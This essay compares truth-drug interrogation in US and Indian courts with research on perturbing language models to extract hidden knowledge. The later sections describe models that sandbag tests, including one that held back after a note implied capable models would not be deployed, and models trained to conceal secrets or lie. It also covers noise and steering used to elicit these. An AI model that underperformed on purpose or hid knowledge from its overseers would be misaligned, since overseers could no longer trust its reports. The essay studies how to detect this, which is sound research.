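In September 1989 Holly Ramona, a 19-year-old student, began treatment for bulimia and depression with Marche Isabella, a family counsellor in Irvine, California. Isabella had told Holly's mother that up to 80% of people with eating disorders had been sexually abused. At the first session Isabella asked Holly whether she had been sexually abused, and said that 60 to 80% of her own patients with eating disorders had suffered some kind of abuse. Holly did not claim to have been abused. She then joined a therapy group in which some of the women had been sexually abused.

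In January 1990 Holly began to have brief visual images of her father, Gary, touching her when she was between five and eight. She later described one as "more like a freeze frame", with nothing before or after it, and in several she could see her own face. She was not sure whether they were memories. In February a woman from the group told her that an amytal interview had confirmed her own abuse. Holly asked for one too, after Isabella assured her that people could lie under the drug only if they had been trained to.

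Isabella and a psychiatrist, Richard Rose, conducted the interview in a hospital on 14 March 1990. Nobody had recorded Holly's account of the images beforehand, and nobody recorded or transcribed the interview. The only surviving record is Isabella's notes on the hospital chart, where Isabella wrote that Holly described her father raping her. Holly later testified that the only new event she recalled under the drug was that her grandmother's brothers had raped her grandmother. Neither Holly nor her mother knew whether this was true.

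Afterwards the others told Holly what she had said, and she replied that she was not entirely convinced it was true. Isabella, Rose, her mother and a nurse assured her she had not lied, although none of them could have known that, even for what she said about the grandmother. Holly became convinced that her father had molested her, and confronted him. Her parents divorced, and her father lost his job at a winery.

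By this account the interview added almost nothing to the content of Holly's accusation, but it greatly increased her confidence in it. Isabella had assured her that an untrained person cannot lie under amytal, so Holly concluded that the abuse she had described under amytal had happened. Untrained volunteers at Yale had disproved that assurance in 1951. Even if it had been true, Holly's conclusion would not have followed, because she was worried that the images might not be memories, not that she was lying, and a person who sincerely describes an imagined scene has not lied.

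A likelihood ratio expresses the same point. Suppose that someone with such images would describe them under amytal 90% of the time if they were memories and 90% of the time if they were not. The ratio is 1, so her description is no evidence either way. The 90% figures are invented, but there is little reason to expect the two rates to differ much when the person already has the images in mind, has discussed them with the interviewer and has come to the hospital to find out about them.

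Gary Ramona sued Isabella, Rose and the hospital for causing his daughter Holly to believe falsely that he had molested her, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The verdict concerned the conduct of the therapists and the hospital, and it did not bind Holly because she had not been a party to the case. An appeal court ruled in 1995 that she could continue her own lawsuit against her father.

### Why the court barred her testimony

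Holly's lawsuit rested on her own testimony, since there was no other substantial evidence of abuse. Her father asked the court to exclude her testimony under California's version of the general-acceptance test. The trial judge refused, partly because the interview had been done for treatment rather than to recover evidence. The California Court of Appeal overruled the judge in 1997.

Holly argued that the test applied only to new techniques, and that doctors had used and studied amytal since the Second World War. The judges replied that a technique's age does not show that specialists agree its results are reliable. They wrote that if there was any consensus about amytal, it was "overwhelmingly negative". They also thought a court needed to examine the interview because the hospital, the injection and the therapist's assurance had given it an "aura of reliability". Holly's therapeutic purpose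 made no difference, because it had no bearing on the interview's accuracy.

The main expert against her was Martin Orne, a psychiatrist known for his research on hypnosis. He stated that things said under amytal are "no more reliable than things said while intoxicated by alcohol". He wrote that the drug makes a patient more receptive to suggestion and largely suspends critical judgement. The patient may respond to subtle cues from the interviewer, turn dreams and fantasies into apparent memories, fill gaps with fiction, and come to believe the result. Without independent corroboration, nobody can tell whether such a memory is reliable. He considered amytal worse than hypnosis in some respects.

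Holly's own expert on amytal, the psychiatrist Colin Ross, conceded much of this. He stated that "memory contamination can occur during a sodium amytal interview" and that the drug increased the risk. An expert's concession against his own side is usually more persuasive than an opponent's claim, and Ross had every reason to describe the interview favourably. But he did not say that contamination had happened to Holly or how often it happens.

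Holly then argued that she should at least be able to testify about the images she had described before the interview. In some hypnosis cases, California courts let witnesses testify to what they had recalled and related before the session. The judges did not decide whether this rule covered amytal, but held that her argument would fail even if it did. She had been unsure before the interview whether the events were real, so the judges could not separate what she had known then from what the interview had led her to believe. A written or taped record of her earlier account, which the statute on hypnosis in criminal cases requires, would have helped, but nobody had made one.

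The court also excluded a second set of memories, from the ages of 12 to 16, which had come to Holly in 1992, two years after the interview. There was much less evidence about these. Orne declared that anything she remembered from the interview onwards was "inherently untrustworthy". Ross did not directly answer him, but argued that the father's experts had to prove the later memories unreliable. Under the rules for ending a case before trial, however, Holly had to produce evidence, and she lost because she had not. Orne may have been right, but no experiment had tested whether one dose of amytal distorts memories that appear two years later.

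The court ordered judgment for the father without deciding whether the abuse had happened. It also declined to decide whether people can repress memories of childhood abuse and recover them accurately. A ruling on that question would have affected many people who had never taken amytal.

### What expert agreement is worth

From 1926 to 1997, judges in several courts came to the same conclusion against the drug, but they were not observing it independently. Later judges cited earlier ones with increasing confidence. *Jones* cited *Lindsey*, and *Ramona* relied on both *Johnson* and *Jones*, which had become the standard authorities. The experts drew on the same clinical reports and the same few experiments, so ten rulings based on them provide little more evidence against the drug than one would.

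Courts also seldom measured the professional agreement about narcoanalysis that they were looking for. Geis and Kamm found only one attempt to do so before their own survey, a cursory effort in 1941 that consisted of a handful of interviews and a literature review. They complained that judges had instead listened to the more articulate and aggressive members of the profession. In their sample of 142 psychiatrists, 55% thought the medical profession accepted narcoanalysis "with reservations" as a way to judge whether information was true, 21% thought it generally did not, and only 1% thought it accepted the method without question.

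A technique that most specialists accept only with reservations is a poor basis for a conviction, so excluding the results would still be justified. But those reservations fall far short of an overwhelmingly negative consensus. Specialists may have become more opposed to amytal by 1997, after the controlled trials and the lawsuits over recovered memories. The judges in *Ramona* did not need to determine whether they had, because earlier courts had already ruled against amytal and even Holly's expert did not defend it as a way to establish the truth.

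The US Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts in 1993, although California kept it. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a trial judge considers general acceptance along with other factors, including whether a technique can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards for carrying it out. The error rate would be the hardest of these to establish for amytal, because researchers never measured how often innocent people confess under the drug. A judge could exclude the interview because the error rate is unknown.

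Judges have described amytal inconsistently. The California Court of Appeal collected several descriptions of the drug from earlier cases. One court called it a sedative that puts people to sleep, and another wrote that it causes hallucinations for four or five hours. In a third case, an expert said that it makes people more willing to talk without affecting the truthfulness of what they say. The expert's description comes closest to the clinical accounts, though it leaves out the drug's effect on suggestibility. Gottschalk's review is a much better source on what amytal does than the law reports.

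### Sanity and the defence

Courts have been more willing to let psychiatrists use the drug to assess a defendant's mind than to accept drugged statements as evidence of the truth. Geis and Kamm found four main principles in American decisions up to 1961. Nobody could use drugs to obtain statements about guilt or innocence without the person's consent. Courts would not accept drugged statements as evidence that what a defendant or witness said was accurate. But psychiatrists could use drugs to help judge a suspect's credibility and character. They could also give drugs without the suspect's permission to determine whether he was legally responsible for his act, if the drugs were routine diagnostic tools.

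The best-known modern example is James Holmes, who shot and killed twelve people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. In March 2013 the judge advised him that if he pleaded not guilty by reason of insanity, the doctors examining him could conduct a "narcoanalytic interview" using any medically appropriate drugs. Colorado law allowed such interviews when examining a defendant's mental condition. The order permitted the interview but did not require it, and it did not treat the drug as a way to identify the gunman, whose identity was not in dispute.

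The distinction makes some sense, because a psychiatrist who wants to know whether a defendant's thinking is disordered can learn something from how he talks, even if his story is false. The interview is then partly a performance, like the aphasia test in the French case. But legal insanity concerns the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crime, which may have been months earlier. To learn about that, the psychiatrist has to rely on what the defendant says he thought and felt, which is again testimony.

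Only 20% of the psychiatrists who answered Geis and Kamm in 1961 considered narcoanalysis at least moderately valid for determining legal insanity, and 59% considered it not valid. They rated it much higher for judging truthfulness. Geis and Kamm found it ironic that courts were sometimes most willing to allow the drug for the purpose in which psychiatrists had the least faith. Two-thirds of the psychiatrists also thought that a doctor who had used narcoanalysis should not be allowed to give a court his conclusions without also giving the exact details of the examination.

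Defendants have occasionally benefited from the same exception. In an earlier and unrelated case also called *People v. Jones*, from 1954, the California Supreme Court held that a jury should have heard from a psychiatrist who had examined a man accused of molesting a child. The man was under pentothal for part of the examination, and the psychiatrist concluded that he was not a sexual deviate. The evidence was the psychiatrist's opinion of the man's personality, not the man's drugged denial, but the opinion was partly based on the drugged interview. What the man said under pentothal could therefore indirectly influence a jury that was not allowed to hear it.

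A court may have good reason to be more generous to the defence, because people usually think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. But the science gives no reason to believe drugged denials more than drugged confessions.

### Drugs and compelled confessions

The leading American case on compulsion involved drugs that a police surgeon gave as medicine. Sheedy recounts that Chicago police arrested Charles Townsend, a 19-year-old heroin addict, early on 1 January 1954 on suspicion of killing Jack Boone during a robbery. That evening Townsend said he was too sick to answer questions. The surgeon diagnosed acute withdrawal and at 9.45 injected him with the barbiturate phenobarbital and a drug that the surgeon called hyoscine. Townsend confessed at 11.15. He signed the confession the next day, repeated it at the inquest, and was later sentenced to death.

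Hyoscine is another name for scopolamine, House's truth drug. The word "scopolamine" came up only twice at the trial, during the cross-examination of a medical witness, and apparently nobody noticed. Townsend said that after the injection his sight blurred, his memory failed and he answered questions without knowing why. A pharmacologist who had never given the drug to an addict testified for him that the doses could have caused anything from drowsiness to complete disorientation, for five to eight hours. The surgeon, who had treated about 3,000 cases of withdrawal and was defending his own treatment, said the doses would not have impaired Townsend's mind at all.

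The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld Townsend's conviction in 1957, with two judges dissenting. The majority found no proof that the police had drugged him to obtain a confession, and thought he had been capable of giving a coherent account. They relied on precedents about drunkenness. Sheedy, a Catholic priest who wrote about the morality of the case, replied that a suspect can be talkative and coherent while saying something untrue, or something he had a right to keep to himself.

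In *Townsend v. Sain* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a confession produced by a drug with the effect of a truth serum is inadmissible. The test is whether the suspect confessed by free choice, regardless of what the police intended or whether they knew what the drug could do. The justices did not decide whether scopolamine had caused Townsend to confess, and ordered a federal court to hold a hearing on the question.

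The ruling on Townsend's confession is consistent with *Lindsey* and *Jones*, in which judges denied that such drugs were truth serums, if a drug can impair a person's control over what he says without making it true. The confession would have been inadmissible on the ground of compulsion even if the police had found Boone's blood on Townsend's clothes, so the ruling provides no evidence about how often confessions under scopolamine are false. It also does not show that the drug can overcome a determined person's will, because the justices left that question of fact to the lower court.

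### India after *Selvi*

Most of the cases discussed so far involve a practice that had nearly died out. But police in India still seek what they call narco tests, usually with sodium pentothal, and judges have to decide when to allow them.

The main authority is *Selvi*, in which three judges of the Supreme Court of India heard several appeals about people who had undergone drug interviews, polygraphs or brain-activity tests without consent. The government argued that the tests caused no bodily harm and that the police would use the results only to guide investigations. It also argued, as House's supporters had in the 1920s, that drugging suspects was gentler than beating them. A lower court had reasoned that a drug interview could not violate the right against self-incrimination, because nobody knows beforehand whether the answers will be incriminating.

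In 2010, the Supreme Court of India held that forcing someone to undergo a drug-induced interview violates Article 20(3) of the constitution, which protects an accused person from having to testify against himself, and the right to personal liberty under Article 21. The court allowed voluntary tests with safeguards, but ruled that even then the results "by themselves" are not evidence, because the subject does not consciously control his answers.

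The rule excluding the results is sensible, but the reason for it is open to doubt, since Clark and Beecher's students kept enough control to avoid dangerous questions while heavily drugged. A better reason is that a subject may have enough control to lie but too little to resist a suggestion, and the listener can't tell which has happened.

Indian courts can admit evidence that the police find through a voluntary test. Section 27 of the Indian Evidence Act of 1872 allows a court to hear the part of a suspect's otherwise inadmissible statement to the police that led to a discovery. If a man who agreed to the test says under pentothal that a knife is in a certain well, and the police find it there, the prosecution can use the knife and the information that led to it, but not the rest of what he said.

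| | Test forced on the person | Test with free consent |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says under the drug | Not admissible | Not admissible by itself |
| What the police find as a result | Not admissible merely because they found it | Admissible under Section 27, but not enough alone for a conviction |

Under the rule for voluntary tests, the interview is a source of leads. In MacDonald's Denver case, a court following Section 27 could have heard that the suspect knew where the body was, but not his story about an unknown killer. But that knowledge alone would not have shown who committed the murder, since an accomplice or a witness might also have known where the body was.

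The Supreme Court of India made this limit explicit in *Amlesh Kumar v. The State of Bihar* (2025). The case concerned a woman who disappeared in August 2022. Her husband said that she had got off a bus and never returned, while others accused in the case had reportedly confessed to throwing her into a river. When the husband applied for bail, a police officer told the High Court in Patna that she would have all the accused tested, and witnesses too if necessary, and the High Court accepted this. The state later defended the plan by arguing that the police needed modern methods.

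The Supreme Court of India set aside the High Court's order on 9 June 2025. It held that neither the report of a voluntary test nor information found through it can be the sole basis for a conviction. An accused person may ask for a test when presenting a defence but has no absolute right to one, and the judge must first consider whether the consent is free and the safeguards are adequate. Under the safeguards, which come from guidelines for polygraphs, the person must have access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate. An independent body, such as a hospital, must carry out the test in a lawyer's presence and keep a full medical and factual record. Such a record would at least have let the judges in *Ramona* know what the interviewers had asked.

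The judges also repeated a warning from *Selvi* that the mere threat of a test might push a poor or badly informed suspect into confessing. A false promise of early release might also lead a suspect to consent. MacDonald had seen suspects confess when a truth-serum test was suggested, which gives the warning some support. The safeguards only partly address these risks, because a magistrate can ask about threats and promises but may not be told about them.

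Lower courts have been slow to follow *Selvi*. In *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, Pachauri (2025) asks how the Patna court could justify its order despite settled precedent. The Supreme Court had already criticised a High Court that made the same mistake by ordering drug, polygraph and brain tests during a bail hearing in Gujarat.

A victim's family may also seek a test. In the Delhi High Court's *Pappu Singh vs The State Nct Of Delhi* (2026), a father whose 21-year-old daughter had died in 2017 asked for narco tests on the men accused of murdering her, frustrated that the police had still not filed charges. His lawyer argued that eyewitnesses were unlikely because the killing happened inside a room, and that consent was irrelevant to so grave a crime. The trial court had refused because the accused would not agree. On 17 September 2026 the High Court held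 that a complainant cannot force an unwilling accused to take the test (Thapliyal, 2026, *Complainant Can't Force Unwilling Accused To Undergo Narco Test*).

The father's argument has a weakness apart from consent. When there are no witnesses, the police have less evidence to check a drugged statement against, so a test's results would often be hardest to trust in the cases where it seems most necessary. A statement that led to a weapon or a phone would be an exception.

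Some people agree to take the tests. Ankita Bhandari, a 19-year-old hotel receptionist in the state of Uttarakhand, was murdered in 2022, and three men are serving life sentences for it. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) has since been investigating claims that a "VIP" was also involved. The claims draw on audio recordings released by an actress, Urmila Sanawar, who said they were of her conversations with Suresh Rathore, a former state legislator. The New Indian Express' *Ankita Bhandari case* (2026) reports that the CBI sent Sanawar a notice to appear in court and give her "voluntary consent" to narco and polygraph tests. She and Rathore both consented on 23 October 2026, according to The Pioneer's *Ankita Bhandari case* (2026). Sanawar said she had nothing to lose and asked that the media have access to her test.

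It is odd to summon someone to give voluntary consent, and a person who refuses in a case this public may look as though he has something to hide. That puts some pressure on him, though much less than a police threat would. Public access would also make the result harder to interpret, because someone who expects journalists to hear the interview has a strong reason to keep to the story she has already told, whether it is true or false. The CBI is separately investigating whether the recordings are authentic, which does not depend on what either of them says under a drug.

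Sethi (2026) reported on 13 November, in *Uttarakhand court orders narco test for Urmila Sanawar*, that a court in Dehradun had then ordered Sanawar's tests in Gandhinagar, Gujarat. Rathore was due there on 24 November and said he was appearing only as a witness, according to Divya JS (2026) in *Former BJP MLA Suresh Rathore to undergo narco test*. He did not have the test. Amar Ujala's *अंकिता भंडारी केस* (2026) reported on 28 November that a medical examination had found him unfit and that Sanawar called this a conspiracy.

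## Perturbing language models that hide a known fact

A researcher who trains a language model to keep a secret can check its answers, because he chose the secret. Nobody had a list of true answers to check Urmila Sanawar's against when the court in Dehradun ordered her narco test. The researcher can also ask the model the same question a thousand times with a perturbation and a thousand times without it, and see how often it reveals the secret in each case. Inbau could only guess whether a suspect who confessed under the drug would have talked anyway.

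Experiments on models could therefore provide three things the amytal research lacks: a count of false statements, a subject with nothing to hide, and a sham treatment. Most experiments so far provide only some of these.

### Restored scores

Noise had its first striking success with models that were hiding an ability. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) studied models that deliberately did badly on tests. Some had instructions to answer wrongly. Others did well only if the question came with a password. Another, Mistral Large, found a developer's note implying that a model too good at arithmetic would not be deployed. Tice and colleagues added random numbers to the models' weights (the numbers fixed by training) rather than to their activations, and gradually increased the amount of noise.

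Mistral Large solved about two-thirds of 30 school maths problems while holding back. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

As controls, Tice and colleagues also added noise to models that were not deliberately underperforming. For each model, they divided the best score under noise by the score without noise. Picking the best of several hundred noisy versions inflates this ratio for both groups, but it never exceeded 1.14 for the control models and ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for the underperforming ones.

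The 10.3 figure is less impressive than it looks. It comes from a model told to answer multiple-choice science questions incorrectly, whose score without noise must have been below about 10%. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise that only made the model's choices random would have more than doubled its score. The maths problems are better evidence, because a random number is almost never the right answer.

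A correct solution shows that the model can solve the problem, just as speech showed that Bleckwenn's mute patients could speak. Anyone can check the solution, however strange the model's condition was. But if a model perturbed with noise outputs the claim that its user is a woman, that is testimony, and the sentence alone doesn't show whether it is true.

Noise has not restored performance reliably either. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, Roger (2025) added noise to the activations of a password-locked maths model. This did not improve performance when the model always chose its most likely next token, and even the best of 100 random vectors helped only slightly when the model sampled its tokens instead. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) added noise to the weights of models that deliberately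 withheld software flaws. For most of these models, the noise recovered almost none of the withheld flaws, although an unmodified model with the same noise still found about three-quarters of them.

### How to plant a secret

Researchers plant a secret in a finished model by training it further on a small set of new examples. Cywiński and colleagues used some examples in which the model acts on the secret and others in which it refuses to reveal it. For a model whose secret word was "gold", they wrote 300 conversations containing hints, such as references to wedding rings, and 150 in which someone demands the word and the model refuses. The word never appears, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

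They trained another model to obey an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, but refuse to decode it. The third model was the one that concealed its user's gender. Training on such narrow material can leave an unnaturally obvious trace in the activations, so they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat for the word and gender models.

They then checked that each model had learned its secret. The gender model, for example, answered 400 two-option questions where only one option was right for a user of that gender. It did about as well as an ordinary model whose prompt stated the gender.

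This check matters because a model can learn to say something false without concealing anything. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, argues that many models trained to lie do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. Its example is a model trained to claim that the sky is green, which may have come to believe it or may produce the sentence as a reflex. Cywiński's models clearly use the facts they deny having, but their denials may still be reflexes, in which case there would be no calculated lie for noise to disrupt. Redlich's volunteers at Yale had to keep a cover story consistent under cross-examination, which is harder than repeating a stock refusal.

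Experimenters also need to know how much a model reveals without perturbation. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found that a secret word in a model's prompt affects what the model writes, and that most models' attempts to avoid the word are also detectable. Cywiński's word models revealed a lot, since another model could guess the word from their ordinary hints 42% of the time.

### Noise compared with a prefilled answer

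In the main test, Cywiński and colleagues asked their models directly for the secret, using 100 different prompts for the word and gender models. A smaller model, the auditor, read each reply and guessed the secret. For each model, they used the layer and width of noise that had worked best in practice.

They compared noise with several simpler methods. One was raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of each next token more random but does not change its activations. Another was prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it.

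| Auditor's success | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Noise in the activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Higher temperature | 1.6% | 23.0 | 59.8% |
| Prefilled reply | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |

The scores for the encoded instruction are out of 100 and measure how close the best of five guesses came to the real instruction. The auditor had only two options for gender, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

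Adding noise did slightly better than an ordinary reply in every column, but raising the temperature did better still. Temperature was a sham control, since it makes replies more erratic without acting on the supposed mechanism of concealment. Dysken similarly found saline interviews as useful as amytal ones. Cywiński and colleagues attribute most of the small gain from either method to less coherent text, which sometimes contained a clue such as a gender-specific emoji. The perturbed model also sometimes ignored the question and gave a hint instead of refusing.

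The gender results allow a rough likelihood ratio because they average results from a model with a female user and a model with a male user. "Female" is a false answer for the second model, so each model is a control for the other. If the auditor was equally accurate with both models, the ratio is the success rate divided by the error rate.

| | Success ÷ error | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 50.5 ÷ 49.5 | 1.0 |
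| Noise | 57.1 ÷ 42.9 | 1.3 |
| Higher temperature | 59.8 ÷ 40.2 | 1.5 |
| Prefilled reply | 95.5 ÷ 4.5 | 21 |

A ratio of 1.3 is almost worthless. The true value could easily be 1, because the stated margins on the ordinary and noise figures are nearly 3 percentage points each. These ratios also describe the auditor's guesses, and the auditor had to guess even when the model refused. The paper does not report how often the noisy models themselves asserted something false, or what noise does to a model with no secret. (There is a control with an untrained model, but only for methods that read the activations without changing them.)

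Prefilling is closer to the trick at Fort Dix, where doctors told half-awake soldiers that they had already confessed. The model has to continue a sentence that commits it to an answer. This worked very well for gender, but the results depended heavily on the wording. On practice prompts, ten different openings had success rates from 45% to 88%.

When the model was hiding a secret word, prefilling its reply rarely led to a refusal but often produced a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues suspected that training had suppressed the English word "gold" itself, so they asked for the word in other languages and prefilled the reply again. The model then gave the correct answer far more often. An investigator who didn't know the answer could have mistaken the wrong English word for a confession.

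Adding noise to a prefilled reply raised the success rate for the secret word only slightly, from 4.3% to 4.7%, and slightly lowered it for the other two secrets. A model may not be using the secret at all when it refuses a direct question. In that case, noise can disrupt the refusal without revealing the secret.

### A model with nothing to admit

Roger did test noise on a model that had nothing to admit, adding it at the seventh of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. The model saw several maths questions in which a square marked the right answer, then one in which the square marked a wrong answer. It usually chose the marked answer. When asked why, it usually did not mention the square, but it mentioned the square more often with noise.

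When Roger removed the squares and repeated the experiment, the model never gave the square as its reason. The false-admission rate was therefore zero and the likelihood ratio infinite, as House would have predicted for his drug.

However, this test was easy to pass, because the model had never seen a square and nobody had suggested one to it. A harder control would leave the square beside an answer the model would have chosen anyway, and then ask the model whether it had relied on the square. That would resemble the leading questions MacDonald warned about.

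Roger writes that noise usually also makes models produce incorrect information, and calls the results so far "lukewarm". Roger recommends noise mainly where someone can check the output, for example when an investigator wants a model to reveal a secret signal and can test whether a candidate signal works. This is close to Saher's view that a drugged confession can be a useful lead.

### Steering towards honesty

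Steering has produced larger effects than noise. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested it on seven small and medium-sized models with the MASK benchmark. MASK first uses a neutral factual question to establish a model's belief, then puts pressure on the model to say something false. A reply counts as honest if it matches the belief. This separates honesty from knowledge, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models have more factual knowledge but are not more honest.

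Góral and colleagues computed an honesty direction for each layer by taking the main pattern in the differences between activations for honest and dishonest prompts. They steered at every layer, most strongly in the middle of the network and more weakly towards both ends, whereas most earlier work had steered at one layer. They used a quarter of the benchmark to choose the settings.

| Honest replies under pressure | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
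|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B improved the most with steering at many layers, from 20.8% to 38.0%. The gains are real, but the final scores slightly favour steering because they include the questions that Góral and colleagues used to choose the settings. Most of the steered models' replies were still not honest. The two Qwen models became less honest when steered with an honesty vector at one layer, even at the best layer the experimenters found.

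In the comparison they call random, Góral and colleagues still pushed in the honesty direction but spread the same total strength randomly across the layers. This shows that the placement of the push matters. A sham control, using a vector of the same size in a random direction, would have shown whether the effect depended on the honesty direction.

The paper also gives no separate rate for false statements, so a rise in honesty could mean fewer lies or fewer evasions. MASK compares a reply with the model's own belief, so a model with a perfect honesty score could still be wrong. These figures are not enough to calculate a likelihood ratio.

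### Facts that the experimenters did not plant

The models Cywiński used had all learned their secrets in a brief round of extra training, so they may have hidden them in an unusual way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies two Chinese models that already withheld information, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, these models often refuse to answer or give false answers. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

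Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 such subjects and kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. They made an answer key of more than 1,500 facts by collecting statements from an uncensored model, keeping those that appeared in at least three of its 20 answers, and having another model check them.

They applied noise and steering halfway or three-quarters of the way through the network, at strengths of 1 and 2, because anything stronger began to degrade the text. They left noise out of the main comparison because of its "very limited performance" on the ten practice questions.

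The researchers tried two steering vectors. The "honesty" vector came from a single pair of replies. A prompt told the model to act as a parenting adviser who plays down serious problems, and a user asked whether it was designed to do so. The model admitted it in one reply and denied it in the other. The "facts" vector came from a set of true statements, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate.

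The two vectors improved overall honesty about equally on the ten practice questions, but only the facts vector reduced the number of lies, so Casademunt and colleagues used that one. Ten questions are too few to settle which is better in general. But the result fits the worry that an honesty vector may partly capture what confessions sound like, because the honest reply used to build the other vector was a guilty plea.

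For the main test, they took ten answers to each question and counted a fact as stated correctly if the model affirmed it more often than contradicted it.

| | 32B: correct | 32B: contradicted | 8B: correct | 8B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Steering with the facts vector | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Prefilled answers | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
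| 16 truthful examples in the prompt | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |

The table counts false statements as well as true ones, which the amytal studies could not do. With steering, both models made more true statements and fewer false ones. When the larger model took a position on a fact, it was right about 90% of the time, up from 76%. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 38% to 52%, so a listener who believed it would still have been wrong about nearly half of those facts.

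These percentages do not give a likelihood ratio because every item in the answer key is true. To measure how often a steered model accepts falsehoods, researchers would have to present it with plausible ones. The count also misses any invented claim that does not contradict a listed fact. Casademunt and colleagues report no tests of steering on an uncensored model or of steering in a random direction. Their use of noise is the closest to a random-direction test, but they did not match the size of the noise to that of the steering vector.

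They did run a control on another method, which put 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs in front of the question. This method worked as well as steering for the larger model and better for the smaller one. Replacing the truthful examples with random chat also made the answers notably more honest, so most of the benefit may have come from having any earlier conversation in the prompt. Without that comparison, the improvement would have been attributed to the examples' honest content, just as Dysken's results would have been attributed to amytal without the saline control. Nobody has yet shown that the facts vector would pass a similar test.

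The simpler methods also worked on much larger models. With the 16 examples, DeepSeek-R1 stated 92% of the facts correctly, up from 26%. Casademunt and colleagues did not try steering on models of that size.

### False confessions to a false answer

The same paper comes closest to measuring a false-admission rate. After a model answered one of the sensitive questions, Casademunt and colleagues asked it whether it had said anything inaccurate or biased. Some answers were false and others truthful, so a model that had answered truthfully is comparable to an innocent suspect. In a variation, they presented the answer as another model's work and asked the model to judge it.

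They also retrained models to be more honest, using examples unrelated to the censored subjects. They then asked these models the same questions and had them judge the original models' answers.

| | Says a false answer is false | Says a truthful answer is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, as its own answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 2.9 |
| 32B retrained, as its own answer | 77.3% | 55.1% | 1.4 |
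| 32B, as another model's answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 9.7 |
| 32B retrained, as another model's answer | 84.3% | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| 8B, as its own answer | 20.5% | 51.6% | 0.4 |
| 8B retrained, as its own answer | 76.1% | 50.0% | 1.5 |
| 8B, as another model's answer | 95.5% | 29.0% | 3.3 |
| 8B retrained, as another model's answer | 94.3% | 22.6% | 4.2 |

Retraining the larger model for honesty doubled its false confessions and added no true ones, which cut the likelihood ratio in half. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the training examples, which encourage disclosure, may simply make a model confess more. The smaller model improved with retraining, but from a very low starting point. Before it, the model confessed more often to truthful answers than to false ones, so a confession was evidence that it had told the truth. (The smaller model gave few truthful answers, so its rates in the middle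 column are uncertain by about nine percentage points.)

Both models gave much more informative judgements when the question presented the answer as someone else's. Retraining made the larger model worse at this. It raised the smaller model's ratio from 3.3 to 4.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The models evidently had the knowledge needed to recognise a false answer, but asking them to confess made that knowledge harder to elicit.

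These confessions came from ordinary and retrained models. The paper doesn't report equivalent figures for models under noise or steering, although the experiment would be easy to repeat. The honesty vector would be the most interesting to test, because it is derived from a reply admitting guilt and could increase false confessions, as the retraining did.

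## Perturbing language models to ask about themselves

Cywiński and Casademunt knew the right answers before they tested their models. Nobody starts with the right answers when asking a model what it wants, whether it has experiences, or what it would do if it thought nobody was watching. An experimenter can sometimes check the last answer by setting up the situation, provided the model does not recognise it as a test, but nobody knows how to check a claim to have experiences.

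Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that Anthropic has committed to interviewing each model it retires and recording its preferences. Most experiments that perturb a model before questioning it have instead asked about experience or about the perturbation itself.

### Suppressing deception

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B while asking whether it was conscious. They found their steering directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable theme. They chose features related to deception and roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and plotted results for six.

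Each trial began with a prompt telling the model to "focus on any focus itself" and feed its output back into its input. After the model replied, the researchers asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly. In the main test, they picked two to four features at random and either suppressed or amplified them. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

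Berg and colleagues argue that roleplay would have produced the opposite result. If the model were playing a conscious character to please the questioner, amplifying roleplay should have made it claim consciousness more often. They suggest that the model may instead be performing when it denies being conscious.

| | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of experience after the self-focus prompt | 96% | 16% |
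| Claims of experience after three other prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers to factual questions | 44% | 20% |
| Harmful content in five areas (1 = none, 5 = most) | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.00 to 2.05 |

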